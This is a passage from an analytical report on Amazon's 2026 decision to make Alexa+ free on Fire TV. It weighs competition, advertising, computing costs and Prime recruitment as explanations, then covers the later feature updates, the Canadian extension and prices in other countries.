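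Amazon was also short of computing capacity. Three weeks before the offer, Jassy told investors that Amazon wouldn't "have enough capacity to meet all the demand we have in 2026", and he expected the same in 2027, as Herrera reported. The shortage seems to have lasted into October, when Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

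During a shortage, a chip that is handling a free Alexa+ request can't serve a paying AWS customer. The request may therefore cost Amazon a sale, which could be worth much more than the cost of running the chip. In its results for July to September, Amazon (2026) reported an AWS operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, or about 39 cents per dollar of sales.

That makes it harder to explain the offer by falling costs alone, but the extra cost to Amazon may still be small. Alexa+ can send easy requests to small models, and people watch much of their television in the evening, when some American businesses need less computing. The extra film searches may also add little to AWS's fast-growing workload. The number of tokens processed by Bedrock, the AWS service that Alexa+ uses, rose nearly 17-fold in a year.

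If capacity did become a problem, Amazon could limit free use at busy times or rely more on small models. It has room to do so because it never called free Alexa+ on Fire TV unlimited.

### Free assistants on rival televisions

Thurrott calls the free offer "the right move" because Google's assistant, Gemini for TV, doesn't need a subscription either. HotHardware also mentions competition from Google TV and Apple TV, and expects free Alexa+ to make people more loyal to Amazon's hardware. Roku and Samsung televisions have their own voice assistants too.

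A free rival matters most when someone is choosing what to buy. Before August, a shopper without Prime who compared a Fire TV Stick with a Google TV device would have found that Google included its new assistant, while Amazon charged $19.99 a month for Alexa+. Television manufacturers face a similar choice. Hisense and TCL sell sets with either company's software, and they would find it awkward to advertise an assistant that some buyers had to pay for every month.

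The choice of devices fits this explanation. Limiting the offer to Fire TV gave shoppers a reason to buy one instead of a Samsung television, which also has Alexa+ (Blanchard, *Amazon CES 2026*, 2026). Amazon also left out the oldest Fire TV sticks, which gave their owners a reason to replace them. If it had only wanted as many people as possible to use Alexa+, it could have tried to include Samsung owners.

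On the other hand, Fire TV owners without Prime already had the original Alexa for free, and Amazon had improved its film search in 2024. Thurrott offers no evidence that the charge for Alexa+ was driving buyers to Google. Many people probably choose a streaming stick by its price and the apps it runs, without thinking about the assistant.

If competition was the main reason, Amazon would probably keep Alexa+ free on televisions as long as Google offers Gemini on them for free. It would probably also extend the offer to other countries where the two companies compete, and mention it prominently when selling new devices. The extension to Canada in December is consistent with this explanation, but Amazon could also have made it to sell advertising or Prime memberships.

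### The price rises two days later

On 21 August, two days after the offer began, Amazon confirmed to Herrera that it had raised the prices of many of its devices. The table shows some of the increases.

| Device | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire TV Stick HD | $34.99 | $39.99 | 14% |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | $59.99 | $84.99 | 42% |
| Echo Dot | $49.99 | $79.99 | 60% |
| Echo Show 11 | $219.99 | $249.99 | 14% |
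| Kindle, 16 gigabytes | $109.99 | $149.99 | 36% |
| eero 7 wireless network | $349.99 | $399.99 | 14% |

Because the two announcements came so close together, the stick's higher price could look like a way to charge buyers for the assistant. At the invented cost of $5 a year, the extra $25 on a 4K Max would cover five years of requests.

But Amazon blamed the higher price of Fire TV sticks on "significant increases in memory and storage component costs", and other price rises support this. Amazon also raised the prices of Kindles and network equipment, which have nothing to do with the Fire TV offer. Apple had raised Mac and iPad prices in June because of memory costs, and Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus had raised prices or put less memory in their products. A higher price for new sticks also brings in nothing from people who already owned one, many of whom got Alexa+ free too. Neither Amazon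 nor Herrera linked the price rises to the free assistant.

Herrera, however, attributes the memory shortage to demand for AI computing, so the same boom that produced Alexa+ has indirectly made the stick more expensive. The increases also strengthen the competition argument a little, because a shopper who must pay $25 more for a stick may be less willing to pay a monthly charge.

### How advertising in Alexa+ works

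PPC Land argues that Amazon dropped the charge because of advertising. Without the charge, Alexa+ can reach everyone with a compatible Fire TV, and Amazon had spent the previous months building advertisements into Alexa+ on the Echo Show.

Amazon Ads (2025), the company's advertising business, announced the first of these entertainment ads in October 2025. When a customer says "show me comedy movies" to an Echo Show, the screen displays a sponsored tile, a picture the customer can select, beside the ordinary results. The first advertisers were Prime Video Channels, which are other companies' streaming services that Amazon sells through Prime Video. Customers could subscribe by touching the tile or speaking.

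PPC Land dates the launch to 7 April 2026, but Amazon Ads' *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026) describes that day's change as an expansion. Amazon opened the format to advertisers who had been buying tiles only on Prime Video, including those with films to rent or sell. Amazon Ads' *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026) announced that the format was opening on 17 June to self-service advertisers, who set up their own campaigns without Amazon's staff.

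These advertisers have almost nothing extra to do to advertise on Alexa+. When they place a new order for tiles on Fire TV or Prime Video, Amazon automatically adds Alexa+ and uses the same pictures, according to PPC Land. One order can therefore advertise a film on the Fire TV home screen and beside Alexa+'s suggestions on an Echo Show.

In the April and June notices, Amazon limited the format to "eligible" Echo Show devices in the United States but didn't list the models. The Echo Show 15 and 21 also run Fire TV, so if they are eligible, the ads may already appear on a few Fire TV screens. As of August, Amazon had not said whether it would put the ads in Alexa+'s answers on ordinary televisions.

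### The plan for Fire TV

By then Amazon had announced plans to bring a different kind of Alexa+ advertisement to Fire TV. Alexa+ Agentic Ads, which it introduced in June 2026 at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in France, let a customer ask Alexa+ about a product and buy it in the same conversation. Marketing Dive describes a demonstration in which a woman who wants tickets to see the singer Jill Scott tells Alexa+ that it is her mother's birthday and that she will pay more for good seats. She ends up with front-row seats from Ticketmaster.

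At the time, Amazon was testing the format on Echo Show devices, with the pizza chain Papa Johns among the first advertisers. On Fire TV, it planned to put the ads in the Feature Rotator, a large carousel near the top of the home screen where it already sells space for ordinary ads. *Self-service entertainment advertisers can now run Feature Rotator ads on Fire TV* (Amazon Ads, 2023) explains that when a viewer moves to one of these ads with the remote, the picture becomes a video with sound, which soon fills most of the screen.

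An agentic ad in the carousel would reach viewers while they were browsing, and they could then talk to Alexa+ about it. With a sponsored tile, the advertiser pays to appear among the suggestions Alexa+ gives a viewer who has asked for, say, a thriller. As of early December 2026, there was no clear sign that Amazon had brought either format to Alexa+ on ordinary Fire TVs.

Still, the June plan gave Amazon a reason to want Alexa+ on more televisions. A household with the original Alexa could see an ad for a concert but presumably couldn't discuss the seats with the assistant. Charlotte Maines, the Amazon vice president in charge of device advertising, told Marketing Dive that she wanted advertisers to take part in "high-intent conversations" as people used Alexa+ more. Amazon announced the plan two months before it dropped the charge. That timing makes the plan the best evidence for any of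 the possible explanations, but it doesn't show that one decision led to the other.

The conversations are also useful for choosing ads. Maines gave the example of losing her young son's water bottle. Alexa+ remembered his age range and that he liked orange, and suggested replacements, some sponsored. She said there was a "firewall" between what people tell the assistant and Amazon's advertising systems. Even so, somebody who asks for a thriller, then a newer one, then one with a female lead tells Amazon more about their taste than somebody who scrolls past 40 pictures.

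### Why a better assistant could also hurt advertising

Alexa+ could reduce the advertising Amazon sells on Fire TV, because many of the ads depend on people browsing. EMARKETER's *Amazon redesigns Fire TV to expand CTV ad ambitions* reports that the 2026 redesign put ads throughout the interface, including in rows of recommended titles. An episode summary for the podcast Next in Media refers to a "six-minute window" in which advertisers can reach Fire TV viewers while they decide what to watch. If Alexa+ helped those viewers find a film in one minute, they would spend five fewer minutes browsing where these ads appear.

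Amazon would then need to earn more from the remaining time. It could charge more for ads aimed at people who have just said what they want, or put ads in Alexa+'s answers. It might also gain if people who found something to watch sooner spent longer watching programmes with ads on Prime Video.

PPC Land sees commercial value in Amazon's figure of over 40% for the top recommendation, because viewers may be more likely to choose the title Alexa+ offers first. On the Echo Show, however, advertisers buy a tile beside the ordinary results, not the first place among them. Selling the first place would probably bring in more money per search, at least for a while, but viewers who asked for a top-rated thriller and kept getting one that a studio had paid to put first might well go back to scrolling.

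*Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon sold $19.81 billion of advertising in the second quarter of 2026, $19.64 billion in the third, and $78.0 billion over twelve months. These results don't show whether any of this is paying off, because Amazon doesn't say how much of the revenue came from Fire TV or Alexa+.

Growth fell from 26% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, excluding currency effects, just as the free offer began. Amazon attributed the slowdown mainly to Prime Day, its big annual sale, which it moved from July to June in most large countries. Combining the two quarters removes most of that effect. They brought in $39.45 billion, about 18% more than the $33.39 billion in the same six months of 2025. That growth is still below the 22% Amazon reported for each of the four quarters to March.

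We can learn almost nothing about free Alexa+ from the slower growth, because the free version was available for only the last six weeks of the period. Even a successful year might not noticeably change the total. If five million households each brought in an extra $10 of advertising, that would be $50 million, or 0.06% of the advertising Amazon sells in a year.

If advertising was the main reason for the free offer, Amazon will probably eventually put ads in Alexa+'s answers on Fire TV, and it may also charge to remove them. The Keyword's *Amazon explores bringing ads to Alexa+ AI assistant* reports that Jassy hinted at an ad-free subscription, like the one Amazon introduced for Prime Video.

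### Free Alexa+ as a sample of Prime

Someone who gets used to asking the television for "something newer" may be annoyed when the Echo in the kitchen can't handle that kind of request, and Prime is the cheapest way to get Alexa+ on the Echo.

According to PPC Land, the division between free and paid features makes sense for this reason. Search and general questions cost little to give away and show Amazon what people want. Routines and Home Modes make it harder to switch to another company's products, because a family that has automated its lights won't want to set them up again.

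Jassy told investors in July that people who try Alexa+ join Prime at a higher rate, though that doesn't show that trying it led them to join.

Free Alexa+ wouldn't have to persuade many households to join Prime to cover its cost. If each free household cost Amazon $5 a year, an invented figure, 28 of them would cost $140, about the price of one annual Prime membership. Amazon would probably need more than one new member per 28 households to break even, because it also has to pay for new members' deliveries and films, although members may buy more from its shop.

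The offer also removes a reason to join Prime, because a household that wants Alexa+ only on the television no longer has to pay for it. If that household has no Echo, a Prime membership would add little to Alexa+ beyond routines and a few other home features. To talk to Alexa+ in another room, the household would probably also have to buy an Echo, and the price of the Echo Dot had just risen by $30.

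Companies that use free samples to recruit customers often end them after a while. Amazon did this with Early Access, but it announced no end date for free Alexa+ on Fire TV, so it doesn't seem to be relying on people to join when a trial runs out.

If Amazon's main reason was to recruit Prime members, it will probably keep charging for Alexa+ on the Echo, reserve most new household features for members, and suggest a membership when a viewer asks for something the free version can't do. If it made Alexa+ free on the Echo as well, this explanation would be much weaker, because people could then get nearly the whole product without joining Prime.

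## New Fire TV features and the extension to Canada, September to December 2026

On 30 September 2026, six weeks after the free offer began, Amazon announced a new Fire TV Stick 4K and several Alexa+ features for Fire TV. Amazon described the features as a dedicated Alexa+ hub, "smarter search that understands more complex questions" and an upgraded phone app.

In Amazon's announcement, *Fire TV launches all-new, faster 4K stick and new remote design* (2026), Schultz explains that the stick comes with Alexa+ already installed. Most of the post is about speed and the shape of the remote. Free Alexa+ gets half a sentence in a list of the year's launches. Amazon would probably have featured it more prominently if it had dropped the charge mainly to sell more sticks.

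### The hub and older conversations

Amazon's reason for the hub is that customers don't always realise what Alexa+ can do on a television, according to *Fire TV is Getting a Dedicated Alexa+ Hub for 'Smarter' Recommendations* (Finn, 2026). The hub suggests requests that might suit the viewer, and selecting one brings up a video that explains the feature. Voice assistants need this help more than most software because they have no buttons to show people what is possible.

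In May, Thurrott quoted Aidan Marcuss, the Amazon vice president in charge of Fire TV, as saying that US customers were already doing more than asking for films. They were also calling up their Ring cameras and asking who an actor was in the middle of a film. He also linked the 2.5-fold increase in use to Fire TV, which Amazon doesn't do in its post about the redesigned home screen.

The hub also lists recent conversations, which the viewer can reopen. Rao (2026) adds in *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features* that conversations will be available in the Alexa phone app and on compatible Echo devices. Someone who narrowed a search to recent thrillers with a female lead on Tuesday could return to it on Friday and ask for a shorter one. A household without Prime would probably benefit less. Its Echo still runs the original Alexa, so only its conversations on the television and in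 the free text chat could carry over.

Both articles list follow-up questions among the new features, but Alexa+ could already handle follow-ups such as "something newer" in August. Rao says the interface now arranges conversations in threads, so the improvement may be mostly in how Fire TV displays them.

### Searches that take more than keywords

Finn reports that Amazon says the new search will do more than match keywords. Alexa+ will consider which services the viewer subscribes to, what they have watched and which titles are available, along with real-world context such as awards, events and cultural references. Suggestions based on viewing history aren't new, since Smith described them in 2025.

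In one example, a viewer who is getting into the Marvel films asks for them in "universe timeline order". Alexa+ first has to determine which films to include, because a search for "Marvel" could also return films with Marvel characters that are outside the main series, such as the early *X-Men* films.

Next it has to sort the films by when their stories take place. *Captain America: The First Avenger* (2011) goes before *Iron Man* (2008) because it takes place mostly during the Second World War. *Captain Marvel* (2019) takes place in the 1990s, so it goes between them. A film catalogue normally records release dates, which would give the wrong order. The model may have learned the right order from its training text, since fans have published many such lists, but it would need another source to place a film released after that text was collected.

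Alexa+ then has to match each film to a service the viewer can use, which is easier if it knows their subscriptions. Using their watch history, however, could make the list less useful. It usually makes sense to recommend only films the viewer hasn't seen, but somebody who asked for the whole timeline would probably want *Iron Man* included even if they watched it last month.

Another sample request is for shows that "were nominated for the recent Emmys but got snubbed". A keyword search for nominees would also return the winners, which the viewer wants to leave out, so Alexa+ has to find the nominees and then remove the winners. The Emmys usually take place in September, so a model trained in the spring would also have to look up the results.

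People often call a show "snubbed" when it got no nomination, so Alexa+ has to work out from the rest of the sentence that this viewer means shows that were nominated and lost. Strictly subtracting the winners from the nominees would also keep a series that had 12 nominations and won nothing, but remove one that had 15 and won only for its costumes, even though fans of the second would say it had been robbed.

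A little evidence suggests that Alexa+ has had trouble excluding results. In a comment on a German article by Ben (2026), *Amazon verschenkt Alexa+ an Fire-TV-Besitzer*, a reader described asking a Fire TV for a fireplace app. Alexa+ kept suggesting Netflix's version, even though the reader repeatedly asked for others, and replied that it understood the frustration. This is one annoyed commenter's account from before the new search, but a request for Emmy nominees that didn't win also requires Alexa+ to exclude results.

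### Alexa+ in the Fire TV phone app

People will be able to type or speak to Alexa+ in the phone app when they are away from the television. Rao reports that they can share a picture or meme that reminds them of a film or series and ask about it. They can also share an article with recommendations, and Alexa+ will turn it into a list of titles to add to a watchlist or start watching on the phone. Anything they start will appear in their Continue Watching row.

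To make such a list, Alexa+ has to find the titles in the text and match each one to the right entry in a catalogue. A recommendation of *Dune* in an article could refer to the 1984 film or the 2021 one, and Alexa+ would have to infer which from the surrounding sentences.

### The November release

Amazon planned to release all this in stages.

| What | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
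| Hub and new search on the Fire TV Stick 4K Max (second generation), Fire TV Cube, Ember televisions, and other makers' sets with Fire TV, including TCL and Hisense | From November 2026 | 2027 |
| Hub and new search on the new Fire TV Stick 4K | Early 2027 | 2027 |
| Alexa+ in the Fire TV phone app | Later in 2026 | 2027 |

Buyers of Amazon's newest stick have to wait longer than owners of the 4K Max. The new stick and the 4K Select both run Vega, and both went on sale before Alexa+ was ready for them. Amazon may need extra time to adapt Alexa+ features to Vega, though neither Rao nor Finn reports a reason.

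The schedule also indicates that at least some TCL televisions can run Alexa+, because Amazon plans to put an Alexa+ hub on them. Amazon didn't name TCL when it made Alexa+ free in August, but these televisions would probably qualify for the free offer in the United States as sets with Alexa+ built in.

It isn't clear whether the November release happened. On its main Alexa+ page, Amazon describes the updates but doesn't say that customers have them, and as of early December there seem to have been no reports of the hub reaching people's televisions. That doesn't prove a delay, because Amazon took months to bring the redesigned home screen to its whole range, and the first households to get the hub may not have written about it.

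It is also uncertain whether people without Prime will get the new features, though neither Rao nor Finn mentions a charge. The new search will probably be free, because conversational search is the main attraction of the free version and Amazon would otherwise have to maintain a worse search for some viewers. The hub will probably be free too, since Amazon built it to teach people what Alexa+ can do and could also use it to show them what Prime would add.

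It is harder to predict whether Amazon will let people without Prime speak to Alexa+ for free in the Fire TV phone app. In the Alexa app, they get only a text chat with a usage limit, so free voice access in the Fire TV app would give them on their phones part of what Amazon still charges for elsewhere.

### The free offer in Canada

On 3 December 2026, Amazon began upgrading compatible Fire TV devices in Canada to Alexa+ for free. Since June, Canadians had needed Prime or a subscription costing C$27.99 a month plus tax to talk to Alexa+ on their televisions. iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026) had advised readers to choose Prime over the subscription.

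A year of the subscription costs C$335.88 before tax. Anyone who bought it only to use Alexa+ on a compatible television can now cancel, unless they want a feature that Amazon still charges for. The terms are nearly the same as in the United States.

| | United States, from 19 August | Canada, from 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or subscription needed on a compatible Fire TV | No | No |
| How the upgrade happens | Automatically | Automatically |
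| Sticks and boxes | All current-generation sticks; Fire TV Cube | Current-generation sticks, including the Stick HD; Fire TV Cube |
| Televisions | Ember sets; other makers' sets with Alexa+ built in, "including Hisense and Panasonic" | Ember sets; select Hisense and Panasonic sets with Alexa+ built in |
| Features that still need a plan | Routines, specific Ring moments, advanced Home Modes | The same three |
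| Alexa+ on an Echo | Prime or subscription | Prime or subscription |
| Subscription price | $19.99 a month | C$27.99 a month plus tax |

Even Amazon's sample requests are the same. Quintet points out that the offer includes no paid streaming services, so Alexa+ may well recommend a film that the household can't watch without another subscription.

The American and Canadian lists differ mainly in the televisions they cover. Amazon's American list is open-ended and could include TCL sets, but the Canadian list, as Quintet gives it, has only Amazon's own sets and some from Hisense and Panasonic. A Canadian with a TCL television therefore has less reason than an American to expect the upgrade.

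The term "current-generation" has also become harder to interpret. In August, Amazon's range included the Fire TV Stick 4K Select and 4K Plus. On 30 September it cut the range to three sticks, the HD, 4K and 4K Max, and said it would sell other models while supplies lasted. Amazon might still count the Select and the Plus as current in Canada, where people may have bought one only months ago, but the term doesn't make that clear. Quintet writes that Amazon gave no date for older models outside the list.

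Amazon has meanwhile introduced the Echo Show 16, another smart display with Fire TV built in, but neither country's list mentions it.

### The UK, Germany and other countries

Amazon said in August that "additional devices and regions may be added over time" to the free offer. Canada was the first region it added, and as of early December Amazon doesn't appear to have promised the offer to any other country.

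Schultz says Alexa+ was available on Fire TV in 11 countries by 30 September but doesn't name them. Eight are known from May, including the United States. The other three are probably among France, Brazil, Australia and India, which Amazon lists as countries with Alexa+. Amazon began Early Access in Japan on 29 October and plans to bring Alexa+ to more than ten other countries in 2027.

The table gives the terms for people without Prime.

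| Country | Alexa+ on Fire TV | Cost on a compatible Fire TV without Prime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Free since 19 August 2026 |
| Canada | Yes | Free since 3 December 2026 |
| UK | Yes | Free in Early Access, then £19.99 a month |
| Germany, Austria, Italy and Spain | Yes | Free in Early Access, then €22.99 a month |
| Mexico | Yes | Free in Early Access, then 399 pesos a month |
| France | Probably | Free in Early Access, then €22.99 a month |
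| Brazil | Probably | Free in Early Access, then R$99.90 a month |
| Japan | Not confirmed | Free in Early Access, then ¥3,000 a month |

These two stages explain some contradictory headlines. When Alexa+ reached the UK in March, MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* (2026) called it free, referring to the trial. GB News' *Alexa+ launches in UK today* said it wasn't free and gave the price that would apply after the trial, £19.99.

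Ben's site reported in May that Alexa+ would be free in Germany until 15 September. If Amazon kept to that date, Fire TV owners there without Prime now have to pay €22.99 a month, and Ben notes that even paying customers will get advertising. He wrote in August that it was unclear whether Germany would get the free offer. If it did, a compatible stick would be enough to avoid the monthly charge on the television. The 4K Max regularly cost €79.99 at the time, less than four months of the subscription.

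Amazon may have chosen Canada first because the Early Access trial there had ended. The offer would change little in countries where Early Access continues. After the general release, Amazon charged for Alexa+ on Fire TV for 28 weeks in the United States and 25 weeks in Canada before making it free. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, but a similar wait in Germany, counted from 15 September, would last until about March 2027.
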